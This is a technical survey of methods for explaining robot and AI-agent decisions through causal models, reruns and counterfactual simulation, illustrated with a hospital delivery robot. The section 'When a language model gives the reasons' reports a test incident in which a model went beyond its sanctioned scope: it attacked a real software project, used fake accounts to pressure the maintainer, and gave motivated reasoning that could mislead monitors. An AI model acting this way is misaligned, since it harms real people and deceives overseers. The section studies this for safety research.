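The definition also handles *preemption*, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. On the morning when trolleys blocked the ramp, the robot also had a deadline. Suppose the robot first checks which plans it can use, and compares arrival times only if there is more than one. With the ramp blocked and the footbridge closed, the lift was its only option, so it never compared arrival times. If the ramp had been clear, the robot would have compared them and still chosen the lift,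 so removing the blockage doesn't change the route.

If the comparison is held at its actual value, "not run", and the ramp is cleared, nothing favours the lift, so the robot takes the ramp, which uses less energy. The blockage is therefore an actual cause under the definition. The deadline is not, because it could make a difference only with the ramp clear. Condition (b) then requires the robot to take the lift even with the comparison held at "not run", but the robot takes the ramp. Ex-Plan, the log-searching program that cited the blockage, would therefore be right about this robot, although its method doesn't check whether the blockage was an actual cause.

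However, the result depends on including the comparison in the model. A model with only the blockage, the deadline and the route would match the table above and count both the blockage and the deadline as causes. A programmer can read the program to see which model is right, but the choice of variables is much more open to dispute for a person or a system that nobody can inspect. Khan also notes an older criticism that such models can't express enough, and thinks many of these limitations remain.

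### Building the causal model automatically

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how to build such a model directly from a robot's *behaviour tree*, a type of control program common in robotics and computer games. The robot repeatedly works through the tree from left to right. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order as long as they succeed, and a "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one doesn't fail.

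The method takes the tree, a log of what happened, and the programmer's description of which facts each node reads or changes and how those facts affect one another. It uses these to build a causal model with variables for each node's decision and for whether the node ran and succeeded. Each fact has a separate variable for each stage at which it might change, which keeps the model free of loops.

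Someone can then ask "why A and not B?" The program restores the values from the moment of the decision and, for each variable that could have affected it, tries every other value the variable could have had. Any change that produces B becomes an explanation. In one example, a robot running memory exercises with a patient ends the session instead of repeating a sequence. It would explain that it did so because the patient's frustration was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower it would have repeated the sequence.

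A fallback node that tries the lift before the ramp works almost exactly like the first-plan robot. In its causal model, the belief that the lift works affects the route, but no node depends on the deadline, so the search can't return the deadline as a reason. This is a clear improvement on methods that collect every goal above an action.

The search tries single changes first. If none produces the alternative, it tries pairs, then larger groups up to a set limit. Trying pairs helps with overdetermination, because removing both the deadline and the need for recordings does send the robot to the ramp. But setting only "the lift works" to false also sends it there, so the search would stop before testing the two goals together, and the nurse would learn only that the lift works. She would learn about the goals only if she asked a narrower question or the search continued.

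Love and colleagues tested the method on 450 random combinations of a tree and a set of facts. They ran each combination once, flipped one fact, and ran it again, which gave 1,800 comparisons. In 1,094 of these, the robot behaved exactly as before. In the other 706, they asked the program to explain the difference, and its explanations always included the flipped fact. It gave about three explanations per case on average and 27 at most.

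This is a good check of the search, but an easy one in some respects. Each pair of runs differed by one fact, so one change was always enough to explain the difference, and no test had two sufficient reasons. The program also had a correct model of how the facts were connected. Love and colleagues point out that the search can miss explanations that depend on a connection the programmer left out.

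### Where an intention came from

Once a rerun has shown that the robot acted on its deadline, the nurse might ask who set the deadline, which is a question about the causal history of the robot's reason. Khan answers such questions by logical deduction in the *situation calculus*, a formal language in which every change results from a named action. The deduction starts from an ordered list of past actions, rules for what each action requires and changes, and the effect to be explained.

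An action is a cause if it made the effect true and nothing later undid that effect. Earlier actions are also causes if they made that action possible or met a condition it depended on. Khan extends this definition to let the effect be an intention. An agent in this framework has prioritized goals and intends the highest-priority ones that are consistent with each other and with what it knows.

Rostamigiv and Khan (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, define an action as explaining an effect if it caused the effect, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the effect.

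In one example, a rescue drone has to reach a destination, preferably passing through a certain place on the way. A controller warns it of a thunderstorm there and asks it to visit a different place instead, which it does. The framework explains the visit by the drone's flight to that place and, one step further back, by the controller's request. It correctly leaves out a similar request that the controller sent to another drone.

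But this example also seems to contain two sufficient reasons. There were only two routes to the destination, and the drone can't fly into a storm it knows about, so the warning alone would have sent it the other way. The request alone would have done the same, because drones in this model always adopt what the controller asks. If the drone were run again without the request, it would fly the same route. The explanation names the request and not the warning because it traces where the intention came from, without testing whether the drone would have taken that route anyway.

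The framework also assumes that a separate "black-box" module has already recognised the intention behind each action. It therefore doesn't answer the question that reruns are meant to answer, and is best used after them. Rostamigiv and Khan illustrate it with the drones but report no experiment, and they assume that every action has a deterministic outcome, that everyone can observe it, and that actions happen one at a time.

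### Training an agent to act on its own reports

A neural network has no entry for "the lift works" that a programmer could edit. One common remedy is to train a *decoder*, an extra network that turns the agent's internal activity into a report, in words or labels, of what the agent seems to believe. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) distinguishes two ways such a report can be faithful. It is *correlationally faithful* if the agent behaves as the report would suggest, and *causally faithful* if changing the report changes the agent's behaviour to match.

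Their agent lives in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with an invented name, such as "dax" or "gavagai", and the agent earns a reward for collecting the duck it is told to. It has to remember which duck is where, and the names occasionally move. The decoder reports where the agent believes each duck is. To test this, Roy and colleagues replaced the report with one naming a random room and checked whether the agent went to that room next.

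An ordinary decoder can't pass this test because the agent doesn't use the decoder's report. Roy and colleagues tried feeding the report back into the agent, but this barely helped. The agent's memory already contained the same information, so it didn't need to learn to use the report.

In their solution, *causal self-talk*, they sometimes reset the agent's memory during training to what it was at the start of the episode, but give it the up-to-date report. The agent then has to rely on the report to know where the ducks are. They compared three versions of this training. The first rewards the agent for collecting the right duck after a reset, the second trains it to act as it would have with its memory intact, and the third trains it to reconstruct the lost memory.

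All three versions greatly increased causal faithfulness when the reports were simple labels. When the reports were sentences, the version trained by reward worked best, imitation had a moderate effect, and memory reconstruction did little or disrupted the agent's learning. Ordinary decoders had about as much correlational faithfulness as the new ones, so someone who only watched the agents and read their reports could not have told which reports had any influence.

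The researchers also had to reset the agent's memory whenever they replaced a report, so the test shows only that a report can direct an agent that has almost nothing else to go on. In an ordinary run, the agent also has its memory and may be acting on that. The reports cover only beliefs about the ducks, though Roy and colleagues think the same method could extend to goals and plans with suitable training data.

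### When a language model gives the reasons

Agents built on language models readily give reasons for their actions, both while they work and when asked. A serious incident in 2026 gave researchers cause to test one of these reasons.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm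 resulted.

In its reasoning, the model treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. This suggests that it attacked because it believed the target was simulated. If so, it should stop once it learns the target is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* with a form of restore, set and rerun. They restored the model to just before it submitted the code, using a summary of its earlier work like those agents write during long tasks. They added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet.

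Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 such edits, it attacked in every observed run. Yet with only about four edits, when asked directly, it said more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the test. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

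This is strong evidence against the model's stated reason, but weaker than the same result would be for a BDI agent. A programmer who sets a belief in the hospital robot knows what the robot then believes, whereas a model given an edited summary could still infer that the target was staged, much as Debrief's pilot inferred facts that had just been deleted. The direct questions show that the edits could change the model's answers, but the model may not have reached the same conclusion during the task.

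Järviniemi and colleagues found signs that the model was fitting its conclusions to what it was already doing, which they call "motivated reasoning". In one common argument, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The plan to attack may cause the belief that the target is simulated, in which case we would not expect changing the evidence for the belief to change the plan.

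Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. This finding depends somewhat on the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three of them, all Anthropic's.

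The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing it. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation. The hospital robot's program makes the same choice whether or not the decision is a rerun. But a language model may behave differently if it notices the rerun, in which case the rerun doesn't show what it would have done originally.

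In another kind of test, Anthropic kept the situation the same and changed the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in the original run, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Something about Mythos 5, and not the situation alone, therefore made the attack much more likely.

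Stated reasons matter for safety because developers use them to monitor their agents. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons for its actions. Those reasons made the actions look acceptable, so a monitor that checked the model's work afterwards would probably not have raised an alarm.

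## Counterfactuals about what would have happened otherwise

Rerunning a robot's decision with a changed belief or goal shows why it chose the lift. If the medicine then arrives late, the nurse may instead want to know whether it would have been on time by the ramp. The answer depends on conditions on the ward that morning, which nobody can rerun.

The robot's forward model predicts a 70% chance that the robot will arrive on time if it takes the ramp. That is a good estimate for mornings in general, but the nurse is asking about a morning when something delayed the robot, and the same thing might have delayed it on the ramp.

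### Working back from a late delivery

To do better, the robot needs to know how delays come about. Suppose they work like this:

- Both routes start along the same corridor, which is crowded with probability 0.3.
- The ramp gets the robot to the ward on time only if the corridor is clear.
- A working lift always gets it there on time if the corridor is clear, and five times in six if the corridor is crowded.
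- The lift is broken with probability 0.1, whatever the state of the corridor, and a broken lift always makes the robot late.

These assumptions give the same probabilities as before. A working lift is on time with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 5/6 = 0.95. The lift works with probability 0.9, so its overall probability of being on time is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The ramp is on time with probability 0.70.

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction means inferring the background factors from what happened. The robot took the lift and was late, and there are only three ways for that to happen:

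| Background | Probability beforehand | Probability given that the robot was late | By the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift broken, corridor clear | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.48 | On time |
| Lift broken, corridor crowded | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.21 | Late |
| Lift working, corridor crowded and slow | 0.9 × 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.045 | 0.31 | Late |

The second column adds up to 0.145, the robot's overall chance of being late by lift. Dividing each entry by 0.145 gives the third column.

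The next step changes the action by setting the route to "ramp", and leaves the lift and the corridor as they were. The last step predicts the arrival again for each row. Arrival by the ramp would have been on time only in the first row, so the answer to the nurse's question is 0.07 / 0.145, or about 0.48.

This is lower than 0.70 because a late arrival is evidence of a crowded corridor. It raises the probability of crowding from 0.30 to about 0.52.

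Suppose the maintenance team then confirms that the lift was working. Only the third row remains, so the corridor must have been crowded, and the chance that the ramp would have been on time falls to 0. If they had found the lift broken, the chance would have been 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.70, the same as at the start. A broken lift is enough to explain the delay, so the delay would no longer be evidence about the corridor.

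A robot that simply ran its forward model again from 9:50 would answer 0.70 every time.

A real trip has many steps, each with its own element of chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same procedure for such cases. The procedure infers the chance factors from the whole observed run, then holds them fixed and replays the run under a different way of choosing actions.

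### The same odds, different answers

The calculation used the causes of delay, which many forward models don't represent. A model might give only the probabilities of arriving on time, 0.855 by lift and 0.70 by ramp. Those figures are consistent with very different accounts of how the two routes fail.

In two hypothetical accounts, which the table calls "shared luck" and "opposed luck", the robot rolls a fair thousand-sided die each morning. In both, the lift is on time for rolls up to 855. The ramp is on time for rolls up to 700 under shared luck and for rolls above 300 under opposed luck. The table's first column of figures is for the ward described above.

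| Kind of morning | The ward | Shared luck | Opposed luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes on time | 0.630 | 0.700 | 0.555 |
| Only the lift on time | 0.225 | 0.155 | 0.300 |
| Only the ramp on time | 0.070 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Neither on time | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Chance that the ramp would have been on time, if the lift was late | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |

In every column the lift is on time with probability 0.855 and the ramp with probability 0.70, a difference of 0.155. But the answers to the nurse's question range from "certainly not" to "certainly". No number of test runs can show which answer is right, because the robot can take only one route each morning. Records of lift faults and corridor traffic would help, since they would show that the two routes fail for partly separate reasons.

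*World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that different learned world models can fit the same observations perfectly and still make different counterfactual predictions. The risk of error is greatest when the question concerns an action unlike those in the training data. The model can then produce a coherent sequence of events that is causally wrong, which the survey calls a "counterfactual hallucination".

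### Assumptions that choose an answer

If the data can't settle the matter, an explainer can add an assumption. The most widely used one comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They call it *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome i happened, and we ask about another action. The outcome would have been j instead only if the other action improves j's chances relative to i's, that is, only if

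p′(j) / p(j) > p′(i) / p(i)

where p is the probability under the actual action and p′ the probability under the alternative.

Their *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome j a score, log p(j) + g(j), where p(j) is the outcome's probability and g(j) is a random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score happens. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the method draws random numbers consistent with what happened, substitutes the alternative probabilities and checks which outcome now has the highest score.

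For the hospital robot, switching from the lift to the ramp multiplies the probability of being late by 0.30 / 0.145, or about 2.1, and the probability of being on time by 0.70 / 0.855, or about 0.8. Stability therefore implies that a robot that was late by lift would have had probability 0 of being on time by ramp. Shared luck gives the same result, but on the ward the probability is 0.48.

The stability assumption fails here because it treats the lift as better every morning, when it is only better on average. With two possible outcomes, stability implies that the generally better route never fails on a day when the worse one would have succeeded, but this happens when the lift is broken and the corridor is clear. The error would disappear if the model represented the lift and the corridor as separate variables that the choice of route doesn't affect. So modelling the actual sources of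 delay usually helps an explainer more than choosing a sophisticated assumption about noise.

Oberst and Sontag's experiment shows a use for such counterfactuals even when the model is wrong. They simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recorded 1,000 courses of treatment by a nearly optimal doctor. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes from the learning program and trained a treatment policy on the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the doctor, although it was worse, and the average over counterfactuals was just as misleading.

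The individual cases were more useful than the averages. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. In one of these, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because it had no information about glucose. A doctor could spot this mistake by reading the patient's chart, but not by looking at the averages.

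Another approach is to report every answer that the probabilities allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for the lowest and highest possible values. Let p be the probability of what happened and q the probability of the outcome in question under the other action. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

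max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, q / p).

For the late delivery, p = 0.145 and q = 0.70, so the limits are 0 and 1, which exclude no possible value. If the robot had arrived on time and the nurse had asked whether the ramp would have done as well, p would be 0.855 and the limits would be about 0.65 and 0.82. On the ward, the true figure is 0.63 / 0.855, or about 0.74. Limits of this kind are more informative about ordinary events than about rare ones, which is unfortunate because people mostly ask about failures.

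Lally and colleagues normally narrow the limits by adding stability and a related condition, under which seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. For the late delivery, these conditions narrow the range to exactly 0, which excludes the correct answer. Their method lets users drop either condition where it doesn't apply. The conditions made only a modest difference in their tests, where the average gap between the limits fell from 0.65 to 0.55 in a very unpredictable grid world and from 0.10 to 0.08 in a more predictable one.

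In practice, the transition probabilities are estimates too. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) widens the limits to allow for this, then searches for the fewest action changes that would have produced a good enough result under every model that remains possible. In one grid-world run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but reaching the goal would have taken two changes. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary. An explanation based on it might therefore attribute the result to a single decision when correcting that decision would not reliably have been enough.

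### Language-model agents and saved snapshots

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a *token*, a word or piece of a word, partly at random. Researchers have applied the Gumbel-max model to these choices. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate what an agent would have reported if the user had worded the request differently.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue against holding the noise fixed at the token level. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When the token-level method is used to estimate what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, it makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose that token with the bear, even though option 2 in the jungle means facing the lion.

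Their alternative infers the background from the meaning of the action. A classifier or a second language model labels the first choice "cautious", and the method then makes cautious options more likely in the jungle. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than the token-level method. But a consistent counterfactual is not necessarily true, because someone has to choose caution as the trait that carries over, and a different trait would give a different answer.

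Counterfactuals are easier to evaluate for agents that work entirely in software, because a programmer can save the state of the environment and return to it. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) points out that the saved copy already contains the hidden facts, so they don't have to be inferred. In the hospital example, this would mean going back to the same corridor with the same trolleys in it.

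A snapshot doesn't determine the random choices that come after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore runs each changed version many times and reports a distribution of outcomes. It also resamples the original decision without changing anything, to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. If the environment doesn't restore perfectly, more runs can't fully compensate. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) found that averaging two replays recovered a little of the performance lost to artificial noise, but notes that averaging can't remove a systematic error.

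*Look Back* (2026) trains a model directly for the counterfactual task. An ordinary world model predicts what follows from the starting point, whereas this one takes the whole observed outcome and predicts how a different action would have changed it. It can learn from pairs of runs that share the same noise, but these are available only in a simulator, not on a real hospital ward. Without such pairs, it has to infer the noise from a model, so researchers must again decide which model to trust.

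### A causal graph supplied by hand

*Action influence models* were an early attempt to explain the behavior of learned agents in terms of causes. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) designed them in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* for model-free agents, which have no world model. A person first draws a graph of how the important variables affect one another and labels the arrows with the actions under which those effects occur. While the agent trains, a separate program uses the agent's experience to learn an equation for each variable.

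To answer "why A?", the explainer follows the arrows from the action to the reward. An agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II might build a supply depot because the depot allows more barracks, the barracks produce more soldiers, and the soldiers destroy more enemy units. To answer "why not B?", the explainer uses the equations to compare what A and B lead to and cites the differences. The explanations are teleological in form, since they end in something the agent is rewarded for.

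Madumal and colleagues tested the equations in six standard environments. They tested the explanations on 120 people, who watched agents play StarCraft II. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who received these explanations predicted the agent's next move better and were more satisfied than people who received either of two other kinds, but they did not trust the agent more.

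Reviewers differ on how well the equations predict the agent's behavior. The 2020 survey calls their accuracy reasonable, while *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls it poor and notes that a later version replaced the equations with a decision tree.

The main weakness is that the explanations depend on a hand-drawn causal graph. They cannot mention an influence that the person drawing the graph left out, and a wrong arrow will produce explanations that sound confident but are false. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the arrows from data, but someone still has to divide the environment into variables beforehand.

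### CEMA, which needs only a simulator

A fixed causal graph is poorly suited to traffic because the influences between cars change from second to second. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CEMA, a method that does not need one. It instead needs a forward model that can simulate all the vehicles together from a given moment. They applied it to a self-driving car whose planner simulates other drivers' possible goals and routes before choosing its own.

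Suppose a car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA then works as follows:

1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates what might follow from there 100 times. In each simulation it records what the other vehicles did, whether the self-driving car changed lanes, and how the car scored on each part of its reward, such as travel time, smoothness and avoiding collisions.
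3. It calculates effect sizes, separately for teleological and mechanistic explanations.

For the teleological part, CEMA compares average rewards:

effect on r = average r with the action − average r without it

It ranks the parts of the reward by the size of this difference, ignoring the sign. In the example, travel time comes first, so the answer is that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal.

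For the mechanistic part, CEMA goes back a little further and also erases the car's previous action. It describes the other vehicles by yes-or-no features such as "vehicle 1 is slowing down", then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts from these features whether the car changes lanes. It treats features with large weights as important causes. It fits separate regressions for the periods before and after the start of the lane change, because the same behaviour can have opposite effects at different times.

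The passenger can move from one kind of explanation to the other by asking follow-up questions. When the passenger asks why changing lanes is faster, CEMA replies that vehicle 1 will be slower than the self-driving car. If the passenger asks why again, it replies that vehicle 1 will decelerate and turn right.

For the hospital robot, the teleological calculation puts the lift's *contribution* to arriving on time at 0.155. With 50 simulations of each route, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.08, so CEMA's estimate would have the wrong sign about 3% of the time. The ranking also depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the energy figure were larger, the list would start with the lift's higher energy use, which is a drawback of the choice and not its purpose. The sign of each difference therefore has to determine which items can follow "in order to" in an explanation.

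Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four traffic scenarios, where the main causes it identified agreed with explanations by the planner's developers. It still identified these causes when the researchers added vehicles, up to 20 in the lane-change scenario, where most of the resulting 180 features were irrelevant. The rankings of causes also changed little with fewer simulations or less accurate predictions about other drivers.

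In a first survey, 54 participants watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In a second, 200 participants used a five-point scale to rate explanations drawn from five by CEMA and the 25 best human ones for each scenario. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half the participants saw CEMA's explanations in bold type. Among the other half, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

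Half the participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before rating the explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was slightly higher in the second group, by 0.11 points. This doesn't show that CEMA's explanations caused the difference, because everyone had rated a mixture of human and CEMA explanations. People who rated CEMA's explanations higher also trusted the cars more, but a general liking for the technology could explain both.

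### Correlation across simulations

CEMA takes its idea of effect size from a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas. They propose that people imagine various ways an event could have gone and cite the factors that vary most closely with the outcome. This explains why someone blames a crash on the driver's drinking and not on the tree. But because the theory is about which causes people mention, it assumes that the candidate factors are causes. To find out whether they are, CEMA has to rely on how the simulations were generated.

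Comparing averages reveals a treatment's effect in a randomised trial because nothing about the patients influences who gets the treatment. The same comparison can be badly wrong in a simulation if the agent's planner chooses the action in response to the circumstances.

Suppose the simulated hospital robot can see the corridor before choosing a route, and takes the ramp when the corridor is clear and the lift when it is crowded. Only the lift can get the robot there on time when the corridor is crowded. But the robot is on time in all the ramp simulations, and in the lift simulations with probability 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. The difference, lift minus ramp, is −0.25, so taking the lift appears to make the robot late. If the programmer instead forces each route in half the simulations, regardless of the corridor, the difference is +0.155.

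CEMA reduces this problem by starting all its teleological simulations just before the action, from the same observed traffic. But the other drivers' goals still vary, and a planner that responds to their behaviour can reintroduce the bias. Forcing the action, as in the robot example, would remove the bias.

The correlations in the mechanistic part are stronger evidence of causation than correlations usually are, because the simulator draws every other driver's goal and route at random, much as in an experiment. If the self-driving car changes lanes more often when vehicle 1 plans to turn right, that plan very probably influences the car within the simulation.

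The regression is less reliable at identifying which part of the plan matters. A driver who intends to turn right also slows down and becomes slower than the car behind. Because these features occur together, the regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. Features from after the lane change are even harder to interpret, because they may be effects of it. Vehicle 1, for example, might brake because the self-driving car has moved. To separate such cases, an explainer would have to change one feature at a time and rerun the simulation.

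CEMA also skips Pearl's first step. It samples new futures from an earlier moment without using what happened next to infer the background conditions, so for the late delivery it would give 0.70. That is appropriate for explaining a choice, because the agent chose without knowing what would happen next. But it would be a mistake to use the same simulations to tell the nurse whether the ramp would have been better that morning.

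A correctly measured effect on reward still doesn't show that the agent acted to produce that effect. If both routes were forced, CEMA would report punctuality as the first-plan robot's purpose too. The inference is much safer for the self-driving car, because its planner does choose by comparing predicted rewards.

### AXIS, in which a language model questions the simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) introduces AXIS, which replaces CEMA's statistics with tests chosen by a language model. The model receives a description of the traffic and the user's question, then sends commands to a simulator. It can add or remove a vehicle, make one carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time, or query what a vehicle was doing. After each result, it drafts an explanation. It writes a final answer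 when it judges that it has enough information, or after ten rounds.

In the lane-change scenario, the language model DeepSeek-V3 reported two useful tests. When the car stayed in its lane, it had to slow down, which shows what the lane change achieved. When vehicle 1 didn't merge, the car had no need to change lanes, which shows what prompted the change. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 described the opposite of what happened, writing that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

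AXIS forces a manoeuvre, which is a true intervention, so it avoids the bias that comes from letting the planner choose. Its weakness is that it uses few runs. If a simulator ran each of the hospital robot's routes once, both would be on time in about 60% of cases (0.855 × 0.70), and the results would give the language model no reason to prefer the lift.

The evaluation used ten driving scenarios and five language models from 2024 and early 2025. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It scored each one's correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an explanation by experts, and gave a second score for qualities such as completeness and satisfaction. It also tried to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from the explanation. Each cell shows the result for the language model alone, then with AXIS.

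| Language model | Correctness (1–5) | Preference (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
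| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

With no explanation at all, the judge predicted the goal with accuracy 0.56 and the next action with accuracy 0.53.

Correctness rose for all five models, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the AXIS explanation from the round the judge had scored highest on correctness and preference, while the language model alone had one attempt. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the average even if the simulations add nothing. A passenger also couldn't select the best round this way, because the judge needs the experts' answer.

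This selection didn't use the prediction scores, so they are better evidence. They improved for predicting the goal in four of the five models, but for predicting the next action in only two. The samples are also small. All the accuracies are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case GPT-4.1's improvement from 0.59 to 0.73 would be three more correct answers.

Preference fell for three models. The researchers read the judge's reasoning and found that the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people might well consider unnecessary. They had not yet compared the judge's scores with those of human participants.

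AXIS did worst when other drivers behaved irrationally or when a building hid a vehicle from view. The language models' queries seemed to rest on the assumption that everyone obeys the rules of the road, so none tested what would happen if a driver broke them. With hidden vehicles, the models either missed the relevant causes or treated every other vehicle as hidden. A simulator can only test the queries it receives, though newer language models may generate better ones.

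The commands let the language model change what a vehicle does, but not the goals or rewards of the vehicle it is explaining. The model can establish that the car would have taken longer if it had stayed in its lane, and that the car would have stayed there if vehicle 1 had not merged, but it can't test whether the car would have changed lanes anyway if its rewards had put no weight on travel time. So when the model writes that the car changed lanes to maintain its speed, it is inferring the purpose from the consequences.

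## Inferring purposes from behaviour with causal and probabilistic models

Suppose the hospital replaces its robot with one that learned the job by trial and error. The new robot picks up the medicine and heads for the lift much as the old one did, but its program is a neural network with no line containing the goal "medicine on the ward by 10:00", so a programmer can't find the goal and delete it. If the nurse asks what the robot is taking the lift for, someone has to work out the goal from what the robot does.

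### Counting what the agent does

A simple approach is to guess a goal and measure how reliably the robot's behaviour brings it about. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, do this without any access to the agent's code or rewards. Someone first chooses a few facts that describe a situation, such as "at the lift" and "carrying medicine", so that there are only finitely many states. A program then watches many runs and counts how often the agent, when in state s, took action a and ended up in state s′. The result is a *policy graph*, with the probabilities

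P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is a decision model of the agent and the second is a world model, both estimated from outside.

The user then proposes a *desire*, which is an action in certain states, such as handing over the medicine on the ward. The agent's *intention* towards that desire in state s is the probability that it will fulfil the desire starting from s. In BDI programming, "intention" instead means a plan that the program has committed to.

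Here is a small example with three states. An observer has watched the new robot start from the pharmacy with medicine 100 times.

| State | Visits | What happened next | Intention to hand over the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 100 | Drove to the lift 80 times, drove to its charger 20 times | 0.80 × 0.675 = 0.54 |
| Lift | 80 | Called the lift every time; reached the ward 60 times, got stuck 20 times | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 |
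| Ward | 60 | Handed over the medicine 54 times, drove off with it 6 times | 0.90 |

The calculation starts at the ward and works backwards. In a real graph an agent can revisit states, so the program keeps passing probability back to earlier states until the amounts become negligible.

The program can use these numbers to tell the nurse that the robot is driving to the lift in order to hand over the medicine, because being at the lift raises the probability of handing it over from 0.54 to 0.675. If she asks how the robot will get there, the program lists the most promising sequence of steps.

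The user also sets a *commitment threshold*, the lowest intention that the program may cite as a purpose. With a threshold of 0.5, the program can give the robot's purpose in all three states, and the robot fulfils it 67.5% of the time. With a threshold of 0.6, the program cannot give one for the pharmacy. It can then explain the robot on only 140 of the 240 visits (58%), but the robot fulfils the stated purpose on 77% of those visits.

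### Results from a kitchen and a road

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried the method on learned agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They proposed three kinds of desire: putting the first onion in a pot, adding more onions, and serving soup. They built each graph from 1,500 games, with a threshold of 0.5. For one agent, they could identify a purpose from the graph 77% of the time, and the agent fulfilled it in 91% of cases. Agents that specialised in serving soup in a cramped kitchen had a purpose only about 15% of the time, because they appeared idle for the rest.

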